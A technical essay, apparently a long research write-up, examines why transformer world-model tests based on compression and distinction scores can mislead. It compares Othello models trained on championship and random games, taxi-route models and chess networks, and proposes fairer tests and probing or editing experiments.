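Very different models can score 0.00 on the compression test because it is so strict. Suppose a fraction *r* of the checks fail, independently of each other. A board then passes with probability (1 − *r*)¹⁶⁰⁰. If one check in 300 fails, about 0.5% of boards pass, which rounds to 0.00. A model could therefore treat individual moves consistently in 99.7% of checks and still score 0.00, as the championship model did. By the same calculation, the random-game model's 0.98 corresponds to about one failure in 80,000 checks.

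The random-game model also has a much larger margin for error. It gives the legal moves roughly equal probabilities, so even when there are 20 of them, each gets about 5%, well above the 1% threshold. Illegal moves usually get close to zero. Small changes in the model's predictions therefore rarely push a move across the threshold.

Expert moves range from clear favourites to moves that nobody plays, so some will always have a probability close to 1%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in every fourth position some move gets 1.1% after the first order and 0.9% after the second, a difference of only 0.2 percentage points. Over 1,600 checks the model will sample such a move between four and five times on average, and only about 1% of boards will pass.

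The untrained network may fail for a similar reason. It gives each of the 60 squares a probability of about 1/60, or 1.7%, which is close to the threshold.

Small differences in a model's predictions between the two orders can also be correct, since expert players' earlier moves help predict their later ones. Research on human chess supports this. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes Maia, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a given level, and which predicted significantly better when given each player's previous six moves. The later version of Maia in *Chessformer* (2026) also takes earlier board states as input, on the grounds that players form plans and reveal weaknesses.

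Some of the benefit in chess could come from repeated positions, which a single board does not show and which cannot occur in Othello. The effect on the Othello test is probably small too, because the two move orders differ only in their first few moves, but a small effect is enough for a model to fail the test.

The way the championship games were recorded probably matters more. The larger of the two tournament archives, which supplies about 95% of these games, seems to record every game as opening with f5, turning the board where necessary. A human reader loses nothing by this, but the board's symmetry isn't built into the network.

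Only a quarter of random games open with f5, so by symmetry both orders can begin with f5 in at most about a quarter of the compression tests. In the rest, at least one order begins with a move that rarely opens games in the championship model's training data. For example, f5 f6 e6 and e6 f6 f5 lead to the same board, but nearly every game in the archive begins with f5, and the second order hardly ever occurs there.

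Any failures this causes are a real effect of poor coverage, but the coverage is poor because of how archivists store games, not because experts avoid bad moves. The model copes with the other openings to some extent, since Rohekar and colleagues found that it chose legal moves 95% of the time in random games.

### Failures long after the two orders meet

A model can fail the compression test without misrepresenting the board at the point where the two move orders meet. *World Modeling in Transformers* shows this for a related model, which Vafa and colleagues trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. For that model, the test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination.

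The paper reads the taxi's position from the model's activations at the end of both routes. This position was the correct intersection in all 146 pairs examined, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures came later, in long continuations where the model lost track of the taxi's position.

A second experiment kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. As the destination moved further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, and illegal turns rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. Both routes still decoded to the correct intersection in 99.8% of cases. Across seven ranges of distance, the compression score and the rate of illegal turns had a correlation of −0.957. In this setting, the compression test largely measured how often the model makes illegal turns during a long continuation.

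The same may be true of the championship model, since more than 50 further moves follow each pair of orders. Nobody appears to have decoded the model's board at the point where the two orders reach the same position, or shortened the continuations to see when the disagreements begin. Without either check, its score of 0.00 adds little to the known illegal-move rates. A random-game model trained on only 112,400 games would probably also score close to zero.

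### How a perfect board tracker can fail the distinction test

The 1% threshold causes a different problem for distinction. In a position with ten legal moves, experts might choose one of three moves 99% of the time and each of the other seven about 0.14% of the time. A model that represents the board and predicts the experts perfectly would also give those seven moves about 0.14% each, and the test would treat the model as rejecting them.

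Nobody appears to have published this objection to the Othello scores, so any estimate of the size of the effect has to use invented numbers. Suppose every position is like this one, and each move in the continuation from the first board has a 50% chance of being illegal on the second.

Recall is low because *B* comes from random legal games, and the perfect tracker allows only three in ten of the moves in them. If a single random move separates the two boards, the model finds it 30% of the time. If separating them takes two moves, both must be among the experts' favourites, which happens 9% of the time. Averaged over all lengths, recall is about 0.18.

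Precision falls because experts may like a move on one board and avoid it on the other. Half the time, the model's top move on the first board is illegal on the second, and the model correctly distinguishes the boards. In the other half, the move is legal on both. If its popularity on the second board is unrelated to its popularity on the first, it has a 70% chance of falling below the threshold there, which the test counts as a false distinction. That gives 35 false distinctions for every 50 correct ones, a precision of 0.59.

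This imaginary model gets every disc right and would still score slightly below the championship model's precision of 0.65 and recall of 0.27. Its scores depend on the assumptions. If 80% of moves were illegal on the second board, precision would be 0.85 and recall 0.26. A good move on one board is also often good on a similar board, which would raise precision. But a model can score about as low as the championship model without making any errors about the board. The championship model's illegal moves suggest that it does make such errors, but the distinction scores can't be used to work out how much those errors affect them.

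The threshold affects compression less directly. If the perfect tracker ignores move order, it gives the same probabilities after both orders and passes the test, whatever the experts prefer.

A distinction test without this problem would still be useful, because a model can predict well from only part of the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later paper led by Vafa, retrained a network that had learned to predict moves in 1 million Othello games so that it would output the whole board. The network often recovered only enough of the board to work out the legal next moves. The distinction test could detect this by checking several moves ahead. The championship model might similarly represent the board accurately enough to predict the likely expert moves but get the rest wrong.

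### The same tests on taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues also trained models on three kinds of route through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. Each route is a starting point and a destination followed by a list of compass directions, and the model predicts the next direction.

The first set contains 2.9 million shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second contains 31 million shortest routes found under 50 different sets of random traffic delays. The third contains 91 million random walks, which start at a random intersection and take a random turn at each step. The table includes results with random detours.

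| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest, 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest, 31 million | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks, 91 million | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

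Training on ten times as many purposeful routes brought almost no improvement. The distinction scores rose by a few hundredths, while compression and the results with detours got slightly worse. The model trained on noisy shortest routes also had 1.5 billion weights instead of 89.3 million. The random-walk model, trained on three times as many routes as the noisy-route model, did far better on every measure.

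If the first model's only problem had been too few routes, ten times more should have helped noticeably. The results therefore favour coverage as the explanation, although the best model, trained on random walks, also had the largest dataset. The amount of training does not explain its advantage, because it went through its 4.7 billion tokens only once, while the noisy model went through its 1.7 billion tokens five times, for a total of about 8.4 billion.

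The number of weights does not explain it either. *World Modeling in Transformers* includes a narrower random-walk model with about 85 million weights by a standard estimate, close to the size of the shortest-route model. It scores 0.523 on compression. When about three in four of its choices are replaced by detours to its least likely legal turn, it still reaches the destination in 77.5% of cases, compared with 0% for the shortest-route model.

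### Whether the threshold explains the taxi scores

The threshold objection is even more serious for shortest routes than for expert Othello, because often only one turn lies on the shortest route. A perfect predictor then gives the other legal turns almost no probability.

Vafa and colleagues varied the threshold for the taxi models, though not for Othello. In these smaller runs, lowering it from 1% to 0.01% raised the shortest-route model's compression score from 0.10 to 0.36, but its distinction recall only from 0.18 to 0.29. At 0.0001%, compression reached 0.70 and recall stayed at 0.29. The compression score is therefore very sensitive to the threshold. But lowering the threshold eventually lets in illegal turns, and at 0.0001% the random-walk model's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.11.

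If the shortest-route model had learned all the legal turns and merely given the unlikely ones small probabilities, lowering the threshold should have raised its recall much more. That it didn't is some evidence that the model learned the map poorly. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a perfect predictor would give zero probability to turns that never occur in training, and no threshold could then show whether it had learned that they are legal.

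The detour results are better evidence because they depend only on the model's choices. Both models trained on purposeful routes produced valid routes at least 96% of the time without detours, but at most 8% of the time when one turn in ten was random.

Measurements inside the models also support this conclusion, though two methods give very different results. *World Modeling in Transformers* compares the activations with the average activations for each intersection. By this method, 12.7% of intersections decode reliably in the shortest-route model, 17.1% in the noisy model and 99.6% in the random-walk model. But Vafa and colleagues' trained probes identified the current intersection 91%, 92% and 99% of the time, respectively. This may be because a trained probe can detect information that a comparison with averages misses. If so, the models trained on purposeful routes do encode the taxi's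 position, but in a less orderly form than the random-walk model does.

All three models also encode the direction of the destination. A model that predicts shortest routes can make many of its predictions from that direction and a rough map of the streets, so its poor map could come from the prediction task as well as from poor coverage. The taxi results do not distinguish between these explanations.

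The training target affects the compression score. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes taxi models that also learn to predict their own next internal state, the best of which reached a compression score of 0.71. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, the same kind of training raised the score of the narrower random-walk model only slightly, from 0.523 to 0.556.

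### How far the taxi results apply to Othello

Coverage probably matters less in Othello than the taxi results suggest. A city map is a list of separate facts, and a model has little basis for inferring that a street exists if none of its training routes use it. But Othello uses the same capture rule everywhere on the board, so a network that learns the rule from common moves can apply it to moves that experts never make.

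Purposeful routes are also less varied than expert games. The first taxi set has only one route for each pair of endpoints, whereas tournament players often choose different moves in the same position. Because the purposeful routes start and end where real passengers did, they probably visit some parts of Manhattan much more than others. Random walks start anywhere, and the tests also choose intersections evenly. The random walks therefore have the advantage of covering both more places and more turns at each place.

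The number of examples also remains a problem, because even the smallest taxi set has about 26 times as many sequences as the championship set. Nobody appears to have trained a taxi model on only 2.9 million random walks to test whether random turns help at that size. In Othello, Yuan and Søgaard found that random games gained their advantage only somewhere above 2 million games, so a small set of random walks might also do poorly.

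### A fairer test for a model of expert play

A fair compression test would take its boards from new tournament games and use only pairs of move orders that both occur in such games. It would count a mismatch only if the model allowed an illegal move after one order and not after the other. Differences in which legal moves the model allowed would not count, whether they came from the players' strength or from a probability close to 1%. Reporting mismatches per move, by the number of moves since the two orders reached the same board, would also show whether the model treated that board differently immediately or made a mistake much later.

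The distinction test could drop the threshold. It would take a move that is legal on one board and illegal on the other, and check whether the model gives it more probability where it is legal. In the earlier example, c4 should get more probability after d3 c3 f5 e3 than after d3 e3 f5 c3. A model that gave it 0.14% and 0.01% would pass, although the original test would count the move as forbidden on both boards. Random guessing would score 50%. The test should leave out moves that experts never play, since a perfect predictor of expert play would give them zero probability on both boards.

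The chess test by Balogh and Jelasity avoids the threshold differently, by checking only the model's top choice. It does not penalise a model for ignoring bad moves, but it cannot detect an error in the model's board if the top choice is still legal.

Any of these tests would also need a random-game network trained on 112,400 games for comparison.

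## Whether a skewed set of games is enough to cause shortcuts

Li and colleagues trained one network on a deliberately skewed set of 20 million random games, none of which began with C5 (c4 in standard notation), one of Black's four openings. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the illegal-move rate rose only from 0.01% to 0.02%, so the network can't have been relying on memorised sequences. The result is much weaker evidence that skewed games are harmless, because removing one opening is a mild skew compared with expert play.

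### Why removing an opening changes so little

The 0.02% error rate may slightly understate the effect of the skewed training games. Li and colleagues write that the network had seen none of the test sequences, but they don't say whether every test game opened with C5. If only a quarter did, and the error rate on the others stayed at 0.01%, the rate on the C5 games would be about 0.05%, still about a hundredth of the championship model's 5.17%.

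The four openings are mirror images of one another, so every board that can follow c4 has a reflected or rotated counterpart in the remaining games. This alone would not help the network much, because the symmetry is not built into it. But many early boards also appear in the remaining games in their original orientation. Li and colleagues, who mention this kind of overlap, removed the sequence c4 c3 d3 but kept d3 c3 c4, which leads to the same board. Players who open elsewhere also fill c4 later in nearly every game, so the remaining games still include plenty of captures along the lines through that square.

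More importantly, Li and colleagues removed a legal move only from the starting position, where the network makes no prediction. In every other position the games reach, each legal move is still equally likely.

Experts, by contrast, avoid some moves at every turn. If they avoided a quarter of the legal moves in every position, the chance that a random 60-move game contained only moves they would play would be 0.75⁶⁰, or about 1 in 31 million. The original 20 million random games might not include any such game.

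A closer imitation of expert play would restrict moves throughout the game. For example, players could move at random but avoid the four squares diagonally next to the corners (b2, b7, g2 and g7) whenever they had another legal move. Good players tend to avoid these squares because moving there can give away the corner. A network trained on 20 million such games would match the random-game model in number of training games and have almost as simple a prediction task. If it predicted many more illegal moves than that model in ordinary random games, poor coverage would be the likely cause. No published study appears to have tried this.

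### Chess networks trained on millions of human games

In chess, at least, a network can learn to track the board from human games if it has enough of them. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship model did badly because it had too few games. He trained two chess networks on 16 million human games from Lichess, about 142 times as many as the championship model had. The smaller one has 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 25 million weights, almost exactly the size of the championship model. Both networks read games one character at a time, so they also had to learn how to write a move.

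The table gives Karvonen's results in percent. The win rates are against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win.

| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Squares decoded correctly | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Moves that fit an edited board, before the edit | 41.0 | 40.5 |
| Moves that fit an edited board, after the edit | 90.4 | 92.0 |
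| Win rate from the normal starting position | 49.6 | 69.6 |
| Win rate after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| Win rate after 20 random moves, with added "skill" | 31.3 | 43.2 |

Karvonen's linear probes sort each square into 13 classes: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. They get about 75% of squares right on untrained networks. Training removes about 96% of the probe errors in the smaller chess network, compared with about 64% in the championship model at its best layer. This comparison is rough, because the games, probes and labels all differ. Even with 99.1% accuracy per square, the chess probes would get the whole board right only 56% of the time if errors on different squares were independent.

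To check whether the networks use this board, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move and deleted it from the internal board by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. He then sampled five new moves. About 41% of moves were legal on a board without the piece before the edit, and more than 90% were after it. So learning to predict human moves did not stop these networks from computing and using a board.

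The networks' playing strength falls sharply after 20 random moves, to a win rate of 16%. Lopsided starting positions can't explain this, because they should favour each side about equally often and so pull the win rate towards 50%. The networks keep more of their ability than the fall suggests. Karvonen took the average activations in games between strong players, subtracted those in games between weak players, and added the difference to the networks' activations. This doubled the smaller network's win rate and multiplied the larger one's by 2.6. A probe for the players' rating classed 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill. The random moves probably led the networks to predict the moves of weak players.

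The championship model could react to strange moves in a similar way, but this would not explain its illegal moves, since weak players' moves are legal too. A model trained on many human games can still have difficulty with random positions. Walker and Lyons's chess networks, for example, tracked the board less accurately in random games than in human ones.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) reached similar conclusions with more games in a later chess study, *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. They trained a 12-layer network on 94 million Lichess games by human and bot players. Their edits to its internal board had an 88% success rate, based on the probability the network gave to legal moves. They also report that its activations depend on the current board and not on the moves that led to it, which is what the compression test was meant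 to measure in Othello. If their network estimates the players' skill, as Karvonen's does, this can be only approximately true, because skill has to be inferred from earlier moves.

Earlier work also suggests that board tracking is hard to learn from a small set of games. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) found that giving a network access to the board during training improved its performance when it had few games to learn from.

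In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained checkers networks on either 22,607 human games or 16 million random ones. The best human-game network generated sequences with 99% legal moves, while the random-game networks generated very few valid ones, even after 600,000 training steps. This seems at first to reverse the Othello result, but probes decoded the board about equally well from both kinds of network.

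I would not conclude much from the difference in legal moves. Joshi and colleagues describe training on random games as less stable, and one wrong character made a whole generated sequence invalid. The human-game network was also continuing its own games, which is an easy test. The championship Othello model made no illegal moves when it played only its top choices.

### Local rules in the random-game model

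Random games include every kind of legal move, but a network trained on them may still use rules that are only roughly right. In the interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) studied how the random-game model works out the state of the board. Their best guess is that it adds up many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

One of these rules applies when a player has just moved to a4 and b4 and c4 are occupied. It shifts the network's record of b4, c4 and d4 towards the colour of the player who moved. This is correct if the new disc traps b4 and c4 against a disc on d4. But the rule doesn't depend on the discs' colours, so it also applies when the move captures along some other line and doesn't flip b4 or c4. The network's record of those squares is then wrong for a few layers, until other rules correct it.

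The rule is very similar to the invented shortcut for c4, which also checks only whether squares are occupied. Random games contain many positions where such a rule fails, so training on them rewards the network for learning the corrections. If expert games rarely contained those positions, the championship model could learn the rough rule without the corrections. A shortcut could realistically form this way, but nobody has shown that it happened.

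Lin and colleagues also found neurons, single units within a layer, that detect the patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. On 60,000 boards, 610 neurons matched their patterns with an F1 score (which falls with both misses and false alarms) above 0.99. Neurons this accurate in the fifth to seventh layers cover 75.2% of the 1,036 possible patterns. The 1,036 consist of the 960 cases of the outflanking rule counted earlier and 76 patterns for the four central squares, where nobody can play.

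The network does not depend heavily on any one of these neurons. Switching off a neuron in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 percentage points on average. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by 15 points. Lin and colleagues think the last layer lowers the probabilities of legal moves so that they are all about equally likely, as they are in random games.

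Some other neurons respond mainly to the move number. The move number helps predict which moves are legal because corners and edges are rarely legal early in a random game and often legal late in one. It is less reliable than checking the discs, since it depends on how quickly games usually reach the edges.

Commenters on the post argued that local rules may be close to the best a transformer can do. Updating the board one move at a time takes up to 60 steps, and the network has only eight layers. It also can't start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is only ready in a late layer, too late to help compute the current board. One commenter compared the network to a fast adding circuit, in which many simple parts work at the same time and none looks like addition.

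I think the commenters are right that local rules are not shortcuts in themselves. A shortcut fails on unfamiliar legal games. The random-game model rarely made an illegal move in the detour test, so its rules, whatever they are, together work on almost all legal games.

### Different boards with the same legal moves

A network that only has to predict the next move can ignore some differences between boards. The boards after d3 and after c4 are different, but White's legal replies are c3, c5 and e3 in both cases. The difference matters one move later. If White plays c3, Black can play e6 or f5 in both cases, but can also play b3 or c4 after the first opening and c2 or d3 after the second. The network could still treat the two boards alike at first, because it receives the whole list of moves again at the next turn.

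*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes a test for this kind of grouping. It gives each board a random label, 0 or 1, briefly retrains a network on a few labelled games, and records the labels the network predicts for other games. Then it repeats this with new random labels. A network that works with whole boards should always give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and unrelated labels to games that reach different ones.

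The test covered five types of network, all trained to predict Othello moves. On scales where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training had therefore made the transformer worse at telling boards apart. All five networks were also more likely to confuse two different boards that had the same legal moves, and the effect was statistically significant for each.

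Linear probes recover the full board from Li and colleagues' random-game model almost perfectly, so these results don't mean that the model lacks a representation of it. A network can represent the whole board and still learn a new task more easily from the set of legal moves, which its original training rewarded it for computing.

The retrained networks may also have been less capable than the random-game model. The paper gives the share of their top choices in Othello that are legal as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another. If the 90% figure is right, they would do worse than the championship model does on tournament games. The paper's examples of wrong boards with the right legal moves come from Mamba networks, which update a running summary of the sequence instead of using attention, so these examples are only indirect evidence about transformers.

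### The random-game model's remaining errors

The random-game model makes more illegal moves when it doesn't always play its top choice. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its own probabilities, and 885 were legal throughout. This corresponds to an illegal-move rate of about 0.2% per turn, roughly 20 times the rate for the top choice.

Their figure of 7.1% at move 58 is cumulative, as their appendix explains. It is the estimated chance that a game has included an illegal move by that point, not the probability that the model gives to illegal squares at move 58 alone. This figure is lower than the 11.5% of generated games that contained an illegal move, perhaps partly because the estimate leaves out positions where a player has to pass. Those positions may be particularly difficult because the list of moves doesn't mark passes.

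Cao and colleagues also inserted illegal moves into games and trained a linear probe to detect them from the activations right afterwards. The probe correctly classified 89% of moves as legal or illegal. A second probe, which also identified the type of violation, did worst on moves to occupied squares. This is odd, because occupied squares are easy to identify from the list of moves.

Neither study establishes what causes the model's own illegal moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that they occur in rare positions that the local rules handle badly, but did not test this. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work. If the suggestion is right, the random-game model also has some shortcuts, in positions so rare that even training on 20 million games did not correct them.

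### How to find a shortcut in the championship model

The championship model's illegal moves could come from shortcuts or from an inaccurate internal board, and editing that board would help to show which. After d3 c3 f5 e3, Black can play c4 because d4 is white. If the model relies on the colour of d4, changing it to black in the activations should reduce the probability of c4 to almost zero. If it uses a rule about which squares are occupied, the edit should make little difference.

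The best edits for this test make a likely move illegal, since no tournament player would then play it. Edits that make a new move legal are less informative, because experts might avoid the move anyway.

Karvonen's results show that such edits can work on a network trained on human games, but can also fail for incidental reasons, such as the choice of layer. When he edited only one layer of the smaller chess network, the success rate was 7.7% at the first layer, 85.5% at the fifth and 42.5% at the eighth. An edit to the championship model might therefore fail only because it was made in the wrong layer or because the probe was inaccurate. Researchers should try several layers and use a mine/theirs probe, after checking that it reads the relevant square correctly.

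Successful edits also need a control. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* describes edits to a chess transformer with 270 million weights, made along a direction in its activations that indicates a pin, where a piece can't move because this would expose its king. These edits changed the network's evaluation of the position, but equally large edits along an almost unrelated direction, for the broader pattern of a king lined up with an attacking piece, changed it more. The network's recommended move rarely changed. In Othello, a suitable control would be an equally large edit to a disc that doesn't affect whether the chosen move is legal.

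Another approach is to look for features that predict accurately only in championship games. Researchers could measure how well each neuron in the championship model predicts a disc's colour or a move's legality, first on boards from championship games and then on boards from the same stage of random games. A neuron whose predictions were nearly always right on championship boards but often wrong on random ones might be part of a shortcut.

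Switching off the neuron would test whether it is part of a shortcut. If it is, the model should make more illegal moves in tournament games and fewer in random games than it did with the neuron on. Taking the same measurements on the random-game model would show how much of the difference arises because some boards are harder than others.

No published study appears to have run either test on the championship model. Li and colleagues apparently edited its internal board only to make their saliency maps. Karvonen mentions that earlier researchers' techniques gave "poor results" on the Othello model trained on human games, but he gives no figures, and it is unclear whether he means probing, editing or both. Rohekar and colleagues removed some of the championship model's attention heads, but they chose the heads by a confidence score, not by whether the heads worked better in expert games.
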